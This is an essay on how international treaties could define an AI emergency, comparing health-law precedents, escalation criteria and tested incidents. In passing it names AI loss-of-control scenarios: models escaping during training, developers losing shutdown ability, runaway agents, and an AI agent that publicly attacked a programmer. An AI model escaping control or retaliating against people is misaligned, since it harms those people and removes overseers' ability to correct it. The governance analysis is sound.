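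The September draft listed three diseases that states must always report (smallpox, polio and SARS) and nine that they must always assess. In February 2005 an expert group met to settle the annex. It added new subtypes of human influenza to the first list, dropped Nipah virus and inhalational anthrax from the second, and added West Nile fever to the second. In five months, specialists in a mature science had changed their minds about several entries, while the four questions stayed. AI is a younger field whose experts disagree more, so a list would probably be even less stable.

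General wording also helped governments settle their worst quarrel over what the regulations should cover. The United States wanted an explicit duty to share information when a state had evidence that someone had deliberately released a biological, chemical or radiological agent. Brazil and Iran, among others, wanted the clause removed, partly because it would entangle WHO in the politics of weapons. Ten South American countries argued that the general test would already cover such an event. The final text does not mention deliberate release, but it includes it by covering disease "irrespective of origin or source", so no government had to accept a named trigger that sounded like an accusation. AI negotiators would face the same difficulty over attacks by states and could solve it the same way. The drawback is that governments can then sign with different ideas of what they have agreed to.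 On the day the Assembly adopted the regulations, the United States recorded its own understanding that they cover every cause, including deliberate ones.

The old IHR limited what a country could do to ships and travellers from areas infected with cholera, plague or yellow fever. Supporters of open standards tend to overlook that these limits disappeared along with the closed list, because nobody could write them for diseases not yet discovered. WHO's 1998 draft would have compensated with compulsory arbitration of disputes over excessive restrictions, but the idea was soon dropped. Governments ended up with a very broad trigger for mainly non-binding advice. The IHR are therefore a good precedent for an AI body that could declare an emergency on a general test and then recommend action, but a much weaker one for a body that could use the same test to order a company to switch off its model.

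Whelan also cautions that the talks succeeded because of unique factors that would be very hard to replicate. Governments agreed on the purpose from the start because each knew that its own safety depended on how well other countries detected disease, though they disagreed about much else, including whether the Director-General should have the power to declare an emergency. The United States and China do not obviously share such a purpose on AI.

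### Truby's definition on the first day

Truby has proposed a general test for AI emergencies. The event must be "extraordinary", arise from the development, use or malfunction of AI, threaten severe harm across borders, and exceed "any single country's capacity to cope". Governments could act even if AI were only a suspected cause or one of several plausible causes. To see how the test might work, suppose the morning he describes has arrived. Payments and ambulance dispatch have been failing in four countries since breakfast, and an official has until evening to advise on a declaration.

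To show that the event is extraordinary, she needs to know how often payment systems in these countries normally fail, for how long, and whether ambulance services have ever failed at the same time. Operators and regulators keep such records and could probably produce them by the afternoon. For other events, there would be no past record to compare against. The first theft of a leading model would be extraordinary simply because it was the first. Many things in AI happen for the first time, so the word "extraordinary" probably excludes little besides routine faults.

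Causation is much harder to establish in a day. She would want the logs of any AI systems inside the payment and dispatch networks, a record of recent model updates, and a way to tell whether the failing systems share a model or a supplier. Private companies hold nearly all of this. They would reasonably look for an ordinary software fault first, since that is usually the cause.

The three causes in the definition also leave a gap. "Malfunction" covers a dispatch model that breaks. "Use" covers a criminal's attack, and also the wheat crisis, in which every agent worked as its owner intended. "Development" covers a model that escapes during training. Theft of a model's weights fits none of them well, because until the thieves run their copy, nobody has misused the model and nothing has malfunctioned. A declaring body would presumably stretch "use" or "development" to cover the theft, but it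 is odd that an open definition has most trouble with an event that almost every closed list includes. A drafter could add "theft" to the definition, which would then rely on a slightly longer list of causes.

The official needs to show only a risk of severe cross-border harm. With four countries affected, she already has evidence that the harm can cross borders. If only one were affected, she would need to show how it could spread, perhaps with a supplier's customer list showing that hospitals in ten other countries run the same dispatch software. Her evidence of severity would be early counts of delayed ambulances and deaths, which are often wrong. Truby wants governments to agree on a severity scale in advance, but the op-ed doesn't define its levels. Until someone does, "severe" has the same weakness as the nuclear convention's "radiological safety significance".

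The phrase about capacity is ambiguous. It could mean that the affected country cannot cope, in which case the evidence would be a request for help, and governments are slow to make those. It could also mean that no country could cope alone, so a disaster that overwhelmed a small state would not count if the United States could have handled it. Truby can hardly intend the second meaning, since he wants the system to help countries without advanced AI capacity. The health definition is easier to satisfy because it requires only the possibility that an event will need a coordinated international response. For AI, the most telling evidence might be about jurisdiction. If the faulty model runs on servers in a fifth country, the four affected governments cannot stop it themselves, however capable they are.

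The clause on suspicion lowers the standard of proof for causation. Truby recognises that officials would need criteria for when a suspicion is credible. Reasonable criteria might be that the failures began minutes after a model update, or that a developer has reported behaviour it cannot explain. But so much software now contains AI that somebody could plausibly suspect it in nearly every large outage. On the first day, the causation element would therefore rule out very little, and officials would in effect be applying a test for any big technological emergency.

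Declaring an emergency on suspicion seems acceptable if the declaration only convenes governments and obliges them to share what they know. Truby's list of possible measures also includes slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Suspicion looks like too low a bar for those measures, because slowing a service that turned out to have nothing to do with an outage would harm its users without ending the outage.

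Truby also wants governments to agree on a common set of triggers, so that officials know when to escalate an incident to an international alert. A second op-ed for TIME, on superintelligent AI that escapes human control, calls for a UN-backed framework with clear warning signs and "crisis triggers", according to *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, a summary by the Centre for International Law, where he works. He seems to have in mind a general definition of an emergency, with triggers that tell officials when to check whether an incident meets it.

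### A test that ignores the cause

Health law mostly avoids the problem of causation because an outbreak is an emergency based on the illness and its spread, whatever started it. An AI emergency, by definition, must be caused by AI. One way to avoid the problem would be to declare emergencies based on their effects, with no separate category for AI.

António Guterres proposed a power of this kind in March 2023, when he asked the General Assembly in a policy brief for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" in the event of a "complex global shock". Such a shock would severely disrupt a significant proportion of countries or of the world's population and have knock-on effects in several sectors. The platform would temporarily bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and others to respond to a single crisis. The brief's examples of shocks ranged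 from pandemics to major disruption in cyberspace and included unforeseen "black swan" events, so they illustrated the general test without limiting it. The wheat crisis could have qualified without anyone having to prove that AI agents were to blame.

In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, governments largely kept the definition of a complex global shock, adding that an armed conflict does not by itself count as one. They affirmed the Secretary-General's role in convening states during crises but did not give him standing authority to activate a platform. Instead, they asked him to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing authorities and in consultation with member states.

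States kept the open-ended criteria almost intact but declined to let one official act on them without asking first. Their acceptance is not much of an endorsement, because a definition with no power behind it is easy to accept. It does suggest that general wording can win wide agreement when the consequences are mild, as also happened with the IHR.

A weakness of an effects-based test for AI is that it works only once there are effects. A stolen model that nobody has used yet does not disrupt any sector, and neither does an evaluation showing that a new system can guide a novice to a pathogen. The health definition deals with this by covering risks as well as harms. A general test for AI would have to do the same, which would again require the official to consider what AI might do next.

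### Preparing without a forecast

If nobody knows what the next emergency will be, governments also need a way to prepare for it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) borrows a method from defence planning. Most governments predict which risks are most likely and most severe, then prepare for those. The paper proposes that they instead identify what they must be able to do across many different crises, and build those abilities whether or not any one crisis is likely.

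The main example comes from the UK, where an influenza pandemic was at the top of the risk register from 2008 to 2020. This was roughly the right hazard, but the country did not prepare for a disease that could also be spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. Lists of scenarios can also be lopsided. Of 15 scenarios that the United States used to plan for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities that planners drew from them was also weighted toward terrorism.

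For AI, the paper considers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattack. Within each class it varies three either-or features, such as whether the harm is intended, and looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. It then examines whether a given government ability (an action on a target, such as containing a deployed model) would apply in that scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

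In the pilot, institutional mobilisation (getting government moving) and joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every way of setting priorities. This supports an open-ended standard, because both are useful in a crisis nobody has described in advance. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop the crisis outright, under which mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model came top with 32%. In most cases, the raters judged that governments could not use an ability in time without preparing it first, and the shortfall was worse for loss of control and concentration of power than for biology or cyberattack. These results are very thin, as the research team acknowledges, because its own members did the rating and covered only 13 of 65 abilities, each rated at most twice.

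The paper is about preparation, and its arguments give some support to both open-ended standards and lists. It warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether somebody has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. An open standard has no numerical threshold to dispute, but governments can disagree at least as easily about whether an event is "extraordinary". The paper also says that if-then commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards once its model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, partly avoid the need to predict. These commitments rely on the kind of capability triggers that supporters of lists want.

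Even this method starts from a list of four threat classes. They resemble the entries in the hypothetical treaty, and the wheat crisis falls outside all of them. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some bias in choosing scenarios may be unavoidable and try to make theirs visible. A government that prepared only for their scenarios would not have rehearsed its response to a run on the grain market, but it might well know whom to call in the other twenty-nine countries.

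## The case for a list with a general clause

A founding text could combine a list with a general clause. A listed event, such as the theft of a frontier model, would automatically trigger an agreed response. Any other event could still count as an emergency if it met the clause's test. In the wheat crisis, officials would find no matching entry on the list and would then apply the test. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations already uses this approach for notifications, though not for declarations.

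The list and the general clause each remove a different excuse for doing nothing. If theft is on the list, an official cannot decide that a particular theft is not worth a quarrel with a powerful government. The general clause prevents a government from blocking action on runaway purchasing agents because nobody thought to list them. Negotiators would also have less to lose in arguing over entries, because an event left off the list would get a slower response instead of none.

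Drafters could also keep a list current by letting a technical body amend it, or by making each developer derive its own list from the safety claims it makes about its model. An amendment helps only if the body makes it before the event or very soon after. A developer's own list changes with each new model but covers only what that developer has thought of. A general clause is already in place when someone has to judge an event that nobody foresaw.

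### Eight gates

The most detailed mixed design for AI is in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares SB 53, the EU AI Act and the EU code of practice with incident rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduces 27 candidate criteria to eight. An assessor applies these to an incident in order and reaches one of three outcomes: "escalate" (international mobilisation), "alert" (other countries get information or help) or "discard" (no international action).

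1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor also records how confident she is. If there is a link to AI, the incident goes on even when her confidence is low, while others look for more evidence. If there is no link, she discards it, provided she is at least moderately confident of that.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, so every incident should go on.
3. Has a listed event happened? There are three: expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards (unless someone has confirmed containment), and a developer's loss of any confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents. Any of them means immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
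4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If an earlier incident had the same root cause, the assessor treats the two as one. She looks back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar products or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. How bad is the harm? She scores it on a five-level scale in each of ten categories, which range from physical harm and financial loss to privacy and democratic norms. The top two levels, "severe" and "catastrophic", mean escalation.
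6. Does it cross borders? Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if stopping it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible. Other harm spreading across a border leads to an alert.
7. Has a contained incident done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? If so, she escalates it.
8. Was it a near miss? If the harm would have been at least severe and the same failure could plausibly happen elsewhere, she issues an alert. She discards anything that remains.

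Only the third gate is a list, and the later ones together act as the general clause. These later gates differ a good deal from the tests in health law and in Truby's definition, because the assessor never has to decide whether an event is "extraordinary". Gomez and colleagues dropped novelty because it isn't enough on its own to justify escalation, and intent because investigators can rarely establish it early on. Without an intent test, officials in the RAND wargame would not have had to name a culprit, although they would still have needed some sign that AI was involved.

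In the wheat crisis, AI agents did the buying, so there is a causal link. The crisis is probably not on the list, since every owner can still switch off its own agent. Three days of high prices might not count as severe harm, but importers in several countries would have lost money, so the assessor would escalate the case at the sixth gate. She would discard the case of the cheap foreign model that alarms a rival government, because the model would have caused no harm and no near miss.

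Gomez and colleagues did not try to settle which institution would make the assessment or what powers it would have after an escalation. A government would want to know both before deciding whether the gates are strict enough.

### Ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework by running ten reported incidents, with variations on each, through its gates. They escalated five, treated two as alerts and discarded three.

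| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use an AI coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of the chatbot Grok mass-produce sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Cross-border |
| Chatbots from several companies contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border |
| Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Severity |
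| A linked network seeds the web with disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severity |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI as cause |
| Israeli military's AI targeting systems | Discard | Scope |
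| School shooting in Canada by a user whose chats OpenAI had flagged | Discard | AI as cause |

None of the five escalations (arguably four, since the two Russian cases overlap) came through the list. A closed list with the framework's three entries would have missed them all, although one that included cyberattacks might have caught the spying. But the ten incidents include no confirmed theft of model weights and no confirmed AI help with a weapon, so the test gives little evidence of how well the list gate would work when needed.

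The Grok case shows what the later gates add. In January 2026, users of the social network X were making sexualised images of real people, some of them children, with Grok and without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. AI was clearly the cause, but no event on the list had occurred. A single image might score two or three out of five for severity. At the pattern gate, the assessors combined the images into one incident because they came from the same capability and product, but the combined harm to privacy and rights still scored only three. The case escalated at the cross-border gate because regulators in at least twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. It would also have escalated at the seventh gate, since nobody can take the images back.

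Elsewhere in the same paper, though, the severity gate catches the Grok case in one passage, and the combined harm is scored at four or five in another. The procedure's designers therefore scored the same facts in more than one way, without the time pressure that real officials would face. They recognise that the scale is poorly suited to this kind of harm. It was built around tangible losses and gives no extra weight to harm to children.

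In November 2025, Indian authorities made arrests in Gujarat over a ricin plot and seized precursor chemicals, along with evidence that someone had scouted possible targets. One of the accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence that AI had helped. Gomez and colleagues therefore discarded the case at the first gate, before it reached the list gate. In a variation where AI had confirmed involvement in making the ricin, the case passed the first gate and escalated immediately at the third.

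So the outcome depended entirely on a fact the assessors could not find out. The accused's chatbot history, if there was one, would be with the Indian police and the AI company, and neither was likely to share it. Discarding the incident also seems to conflict with the framework's own rules, under which an assessor should provisionally keep an incident when the evidence on AI's role is incomplete. The paper describes AI's role in this case as unknown. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected CBRN cases need a "hold for investigation" status. That seems sensible, and their rule for low confidence already comes close to it. For a treaty, a list offers less protection than it appears to if officials must first prove that AI was involved, particularly for weapons, where that proof is likely to be secret.

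The scope gate has a similar problem. As written, the framework excludes no field, but in the test the targeting systems were excluded because they were military. The paper estimated that this case was the most severe of the ten, with a severity of five. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary for the online forum LessWrong, also describes the gate as screening out military uses. Gomez and colleagues suggest that such cases could be passed to another body or at least recorded.

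The authors chose the incidents, designed the gates and did the sorting, so all of these results rest on their judgement. They accept that other assessors might have sorted some cases differently. There was also no agreed answer to check against, so the test cannot show how often the criteria miss emergencies or raise false alarms. It is better evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply than of whether they give the right answer. The authors propose repeating the exercise with policymakers, developers and the public.

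### How criteria miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues compared existing rules with their own and found three ways of writing criteria that lead officials to miss incidents. Their shorter paper on the same tests adds a fourth.

The most familiar approach is to require confirmed harm, as most of the entries in SB 53 do. The paper's new example is the Canadian shooting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not tell the police, because its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk had not been met. The example is odd because the paper's own framework excludes the case, treating AI as a possible means of detection and not a cause. Still, it shows how much can depend on a threshold that a company sets for itself.

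Criteria can also fail by assessing incidents one at a time. SB 53 counts the deaths and damage from "a single incident", so it never adds together thousands of small harms. The pattern gate is meant to fix this, but investigators linked the Russian incidents to one another months or years after they happened. By then the 30-, 60- and 90-day windows would have closed, and the framework has no way to reopen them. The link was also a shared adversary, which is not one of the three kinds of root cause. Most of the incidents left no useful trace in any AI company's systems, so even a body that could see every developer's data would have missed the connection, which intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors made.

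Another weakness is wording borrowed from law that nobody can test quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite the AI Act's entry on fundamental rights as an example, and suggest that officials agree in advance on measurable signs of an infringement. The same criticism applies at least as strongly to general clauses, because "serious cross-border risk" is no easier to measure. Treaty negotiators could copy their remedy with little effort by trying the draft wording on a dozen past incidents and rewriting whatever participants cannot agree on.

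The fourth pattern is harm that never stops. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or more than 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic found severe forms of what it calls disempowerment, such as a distorted sense of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with its model Claude, and mild forms in one in 50 to one in 70. These harms have no starting date and occur wherever people use the products, so they would always meet the cross-border criterion. Officials would have to either accept a permanent emergency, which would soon become meaningless, or ignore the harm.

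The proposed solution comes from banking, where regulators expect some fraud every month and step in when losses rise above an agreed tolerance. AI companies would first have to measure the same things, whereas the risk signs OpenAI measures and the disempowerment Anthropic measures now overlap only partly. They would then have to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Only after that could anyone set a tolerance, and until then each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal. The idea seems right, and it suggests that an emergency text should cover sudden rises in a continuing harm and leave the harm itself to ordinary regulation. WHO's standing advice on long-running hazards is a rough parallel.

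### When developers look for new risks themselves

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also combines a short list with an open part. Developers must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks from their models, under broad headings that include public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

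Here the developer applies the open part to its own model before anything has gone wrong. That is a good way to find risks early, because the developer knows the model best, but it is much less useful for an emergency. Gomez and colleagues note that the provisions on identifying risks do not feed into the duty to notify, so a developer could identify and record a new danger without creating a new trigger for notification. A danger that comes from many companies' products interacting, like the wheat crisis, may also not look like a risk of any one model.

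The code's list also differs from the one in the eight-gate framework. Both include CBRN and loss of control, but the code adds cyber offence and manipulation, whereas Gomez and colleagues add theft of weights. The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes, since the code lists kinds of risk to assess and the framework lists events that warrant an urgent alert. Still, two groups working on the same problem within a year of each other chose noticeably different entries. In a treaty with a closed list, every such choice would determine whether some events could ever count as emergencies, whereas with a general clause it would affect only how quickly they could be declared.

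### Thresholds that a technical body can change

If governments will not accept a general clause, they might accept a list that someone can update. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed example. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The draft agreement is not an emergency treaty, because it would halt progress towards such AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist yet, but the draft has precise triggers and a procedure for changing them.

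The main triggers are amounts of computing. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 begins to apply. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over wording, as with the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974.

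Numerical thresholds go out of date, however, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations two years from now would match one trained with about 9 × 10^24 today, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold would become more capable each year.

The draft therefore sets up a technical body whose Director-General can propose new thresholds. When inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change some of them immediately, including the computing limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

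This is a clever answer to the worry about consent, because a government that accepts it gives up control for a month at most. The period may be shorter, since the draft also gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions in general, and Article III does not make clear whether a member could use it before the thirty days are up. The procedure would also work worst in the most important cases. If China's companies had found a training method that stayed below the threshold, the United States would want to lower the threshold and China might well refuse, and the same would be true with the roles reversed.

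The draft is not a closed list, despite all its numbers. It defines dangerous AI activities as those that "substantially increase the risk" of superintelligence, and the technical body's work may elaborate on what this covers. The body may also order a pause in any monitored training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the draft sets no numerical threshold for "worrisome". This general clause applies only to training runs that governments have already agreed to put under inspection.

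Whoever amends a list also needs evidence that it is out of date. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on expert discussions about red lines and incident monitoring, links the two because records of real incidents can show which red lines are missing or badly drawn. Gomez and colleagues want regular reviews of their own three listed events, and cite the AI Act's annual review of prohibited practices as a model. But the power to amend is not enough by itself. The World Health Assembly could have added diseases throughout the years when its list covered only a handful of old ones, and it never did.

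### Lists built from a developer's own claims

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) suggests letting each developer's promises define what counts as an incident. The reports would go to a US government agency, so an international version would be an extension by analogy.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a written argument that the model does not threaten national security. The case would consist of specific claims, each supported by evidence, mostly test results. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in the case, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise to intercept the control traffic of critical infrastructure, then discover that the model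 has been coaching an attacker to do this at an electricity substation. The developer would have to report this because the claim was wrong, even if there was no power cut.

Ortega modelled this on other dangerous industries. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to notify the regulator that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. By contrast, the OECD's general definition covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega imagines a company learning that its system will be used to strengthen an attack meant to overload a water treatment plant with internet traffic. The staff on duty may know too little about water plants to judge whether serious harm is plausible. They could more easily check the attack against a written claim about what the model cannot do.

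The most attractive feature of the list is that it updates with each new model, because each model needs a new safety case. The developer also does much of the interpretation before a crisis. But the developer has a reason to claim as little as possible, because every claim is a possible incident. Ortega recognises this and suggests that the agency review each case in advance and insist on some high-level claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Such a claim would catch nearly any serious cyber event, but it would also bring back the general test, since somebody would have to decide during the crisis what is "unacceptable". Ortega also doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

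The proposal poses further difficulties for an international body. The same event might be an incident for one company but not for another that had promised less. The proposal covers models only after public release, so it would miss the theft of an unreleased one, although Ortega thinks developers could write their cases earlier. The wheat crisis would count only if a developer had claimed that its agents would not destabilise a market. Ortega mentions automated trading as a threat that future cases might address, but few companies seem likely to volunteer that claim.

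### Does the clause swallow the list?

Critics of the mixed design say that the general clause makes the list pointless. If the clause covers any "extraordinary event with serious cross-border risk", it presumably covers everything on the list already. A parliament that wanted to know exactly what it was giving up would be no better off than under a purely open-ended standard, and a rival of the cheap foreign model could try to use the clause against it.

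The objection is correct about coverage, as the eight-gate framework illustrates. Its list is narrow and its severity gate is demanding, but its cross-border gate has no minimum level of harm. If a booking agent overcharged a few dozen customers in France and Belgium, an assessor who followed the flowchart literally would have to call for international mobilisation. The Moltbook exposure might have escalated too, since the roughly 35,000 leaked email addresses presumably belonged to people in more than one country. Gomez and colleagues kept it to an alert, which seems right, but they relied more on good sense than on their rules. Most popular AI products have users in dozens of countries, so this gate could make the others nearly irrelevant. Requiring at least "substantial" harm, the middle of the scale, at this gate would help.

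A list still removes the freedom to do nothing when a listed event occurs, which a general test cannot do. This does not reassure a government worried about overreach, so supporters of the mixed design need ways to make the clause harder to use than the list.

One way to limit the general clause is to set a higher bar for unlisted events. Listed events could qualify before causing any harm, while unlisted events would qualify only after causing severe harm. The severity gate relates to the list gate in roughly this way. But a new kind of danger would then have to hurt people before anyone could declare it an emergency, which defeats much of the purpose of a clause for the unforeseen. The eight-gate framework partly addresses this problem by allowing an alert for a near miss.

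Requiring a stricter vote for unlisted events avoids that problem. A single official might declare an emergency over a listed event, while an unlisted event would need the votes of, say, two-thirds of the member states. The test could then include risks as well as harms, since the protection would come from the number of governments that had to agree. But votes take time, and some governments will have an interest in the outcome. In the wheat crisis, those whose buyers had already secured their grain might not be in a hurry to vote.

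The most promising limit may be on what the body can do after declaring an emergency under the clause. It could call governments together, share information and recommend action, but binding measures such as a shutdown order would be reserved for listed events. A parliament would then know in advance every event that could lead to an order. In the wheat crisis, recommending that all the owners switch off together may be enough.

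Drafters would have to word the general clause carefully, because courts often read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it. If the text said "theft of a frontier model, a cyberattack by AI, loss of control and other grave events", a lawyer could argue that the wheat crisis was different in kind, because nobody had attacked anything and no system had escaped. That reading would reassure critics of the clause, but it would exclude the sort of event the clause is meant to catch. Drafters who want such events covered should put the general test in a separate article.

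A clause with only mild consequences would fail if some owners refused to switch off and prices kept rising. The body would then need binding power over an unlisted event. Governments could prepare for this by borrowing the thirty-day rule from the superintelligence draft. The body could then add the event to the list at once, but the entry would lapse after thirty days unless governments confirmed it.

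## Whether a list would miss the dangers that matter

Governments need a way to add events to a list quickly only if the list would otherwise miss something serious. Any list will miss some real emergencies and any general test will raise some false alarms, so drafters need to know how many of each to expect and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Nobody has these figures for AI. Researchers have estimated them for Annex 2, the flowchart that states use to decide what to report to WHO. Their studies test only notification, so they provide little evidence about how well an official would choose which events to declare emergencies.

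### When it pays to decide in advance

The law professor Louis Kaplow gave the best-known economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules, whose requirements lawmakers work out before anyone acts, from standards, whose requirements a court or official works out afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for the people trying to obey them and for the officials judging their conduct. If the same situation comes up thousands of times, it takes less work to settle it once in advance. If it comes up every twenty years and never twice in the same form, most of the drafting effort is wasted.

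For AI, this reasoning favours a list at the notification step. Large companies deal with security incidents all the time, and their engineers need to know quickly which ones to report. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. International emergencies would be rare and unlike one another, so his reasoning favours a general test at the declaration step.

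The harm that mistakes could cause suggests nearly the opposite, with broad criteria for notification and tight wording for any declaration that leads to binding orders. Both arguments seem right, but the first is about the effort of reaching a decision and the second is about the harm from a wrong one. In an AI emergency, that harm would probably be much greater than the effort.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated law. In principle, a rule with enough entries and exceptions could match the results of any standard, though people often complain that rules miss cases. Some lists miss things only because their drafters stopped too early. Drafters cannot avoid other omissions, such as the absence of SARS from a list of diseases written in 1990, when nobody knew that it existed.

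### 175 disease events put through the general test

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested Annex 2 the way doctors test a screening method. The study took 175 events from a published catalogue of emerging diseases, working backwards from the most recent. Some were new pathogens, some drug-resistant strains, and others known infections that had become more common. One investigator used what was known at the time to answer Annex 2's four questions for each event, counting two yeses as a duty to report. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight whether the event had been of international concern.

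The experts found 46 events of international concern. The investigator would have reported 124 events, including 44 of the 46, so the flowchart's sensitivity (the share of these events it catches) was 95.6%. The other 80 reports, nearly two in three, would have been false alarms. The investigator would have correctly left out only 49 of the 129 events that were not of international concern, a specificity of 38%.

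Edelstein and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile, because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than reading an unnecessary report. They add that states were filing few enough reports for WHO to cope with the false ones, but that this might change if the volume grew. In that case they would tighten the questions about whether an event is serious and whether it is unusual. The investigator's answers matched the experts' later verdict in only 50% of cases on seriousness and 58% on unusualness, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on restrictions on travel or trade.

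This is a problem for anyone drafting a general test for AI. Truby's definition depends heavily on the words "extraordinary" and "severe", and deciding whether they apply means answering almost the same questions as the two that did worst. The investigator predicted international spread much better, but a question about spread would filter out very little in AI. The cross-border gate in the eight-gate framework has the same problem.

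The results probably make Annex 2 look better than it is, because the experts judged each event by answering Annex 2's own four questions in the past tense. The study therefore could not detect a kind of emergency that those questions fail to cover. The results may also make Annex 2 look worse than it is, because the investigator put every event through the flowchart, while a real official would use common sense to drop the obviously minor ones first. Governments used to hide outbreaks of listed diseases for reasons such as protecting tourism, and a study on paper cannot show how often they would do the same under a general test.

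### How officials answer the same questions

Officials in 190 countries may apply a general test differently, even if one trained reader would apply it sensibly. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, using a survey that ran from November 2009 to January 2010. They invited the national offices that report to WHO to judge ten invented events, and 142 countries replied. The events included arsenic in drinking water, a toxin in wheat, a moderate rise in dengue cases and a single case of polio. A panel of seven experts judged the same events separately.

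The experts considered five of the events reportable, and a median of 82% of the national offices agreed with them. For the four events that the experts would not have reported, median agreement was 51%, about what chance would produce. The experts disagreed about the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, which 78% of the offices would have reported. General questions worked well for plainly dangerous events but badly for borderline ones, which are also the events governments are most likely to quarrel over.

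The polio case is a small test of a closed list, because polio is one of the four diseases that states must always report without considering the general questions. Yet no more than 91% of the offices agreed with the experts on any of the five reportable events, including polio. So at least 9% would not have reported polio or did not know whether they should. The survey made participants answer the general questions for polio too, which may have misled some of them, but a list still does not guarantee that people will follow it.

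Officials at 64% of the offices also broke the two-yes rule at least once, either by not reporting an event after answering yes to two or more questions or by reporting one with fewer than two. These departures made up 15% of all decisions, and they improved the results. If every office had followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have correctly left out only one of the four events that did not need a report, instead of two, and would not have caught significantly more of the events that did. The officials were apparently using judgement that the flowchart does not capture. That is reassuring if they are honest, but less so in a treaty between rivals, because outsiders cannot tell sensible judgement from a convenient excuse.

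Haustein and colleagues recommend more guidance, clearer definitions and more specific criteria, though they also think the rules' breadth helps with unforeseen threats. They cite a WHO audit which found that the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". So WHO was missing events mostly because nobody reported them, and neither a better list nor a better open-ended question would fix that.

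### How much worse than a false alarm a miss has to be

The study of 175 events provides figures for a general test, which we can compare with hypothetical figures for a list. Suppose a closed list would have caught 30 of the 46 real emergencies and raised only 5 false alarms.

| | Real emergencies caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test (measured) | 44 | 2 | 80 |
| Closed list (invented) | 30 | 16 | 5 |

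The list produces 16 misses and 5 false alarms, while the general test produces 2 misses and 80 false alarms. The general test therefore avoids 14 misses but adds 75 false alarms. If all misses are equally harmful, and all false alarms are equally harmful, the general test does less total harm only when a miss is more than about 5.4 times (75/14) as harmful as a false alarm.

The invented list probably catches more emergencies than an actual list could have. Of the 46 real emergencies, 19 involved new pathogens, which a list of named diseases written beforehand could hardly have included, so such a list could have caught at most 27. With 27 catches and the same 5 false alarms, the threshold falls to about 4.4.

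For notification, the general test is clearly better, since a missed epidemic can kill thousands of people and a false alarm wastes only some hours of work. It is probably also better for a declaration that brings only advice. For an order to switch off a model that hospitals and banks use, a miss may well be less than 5.4 times as harmful as a false alarm, in which case the list would be the better choice.

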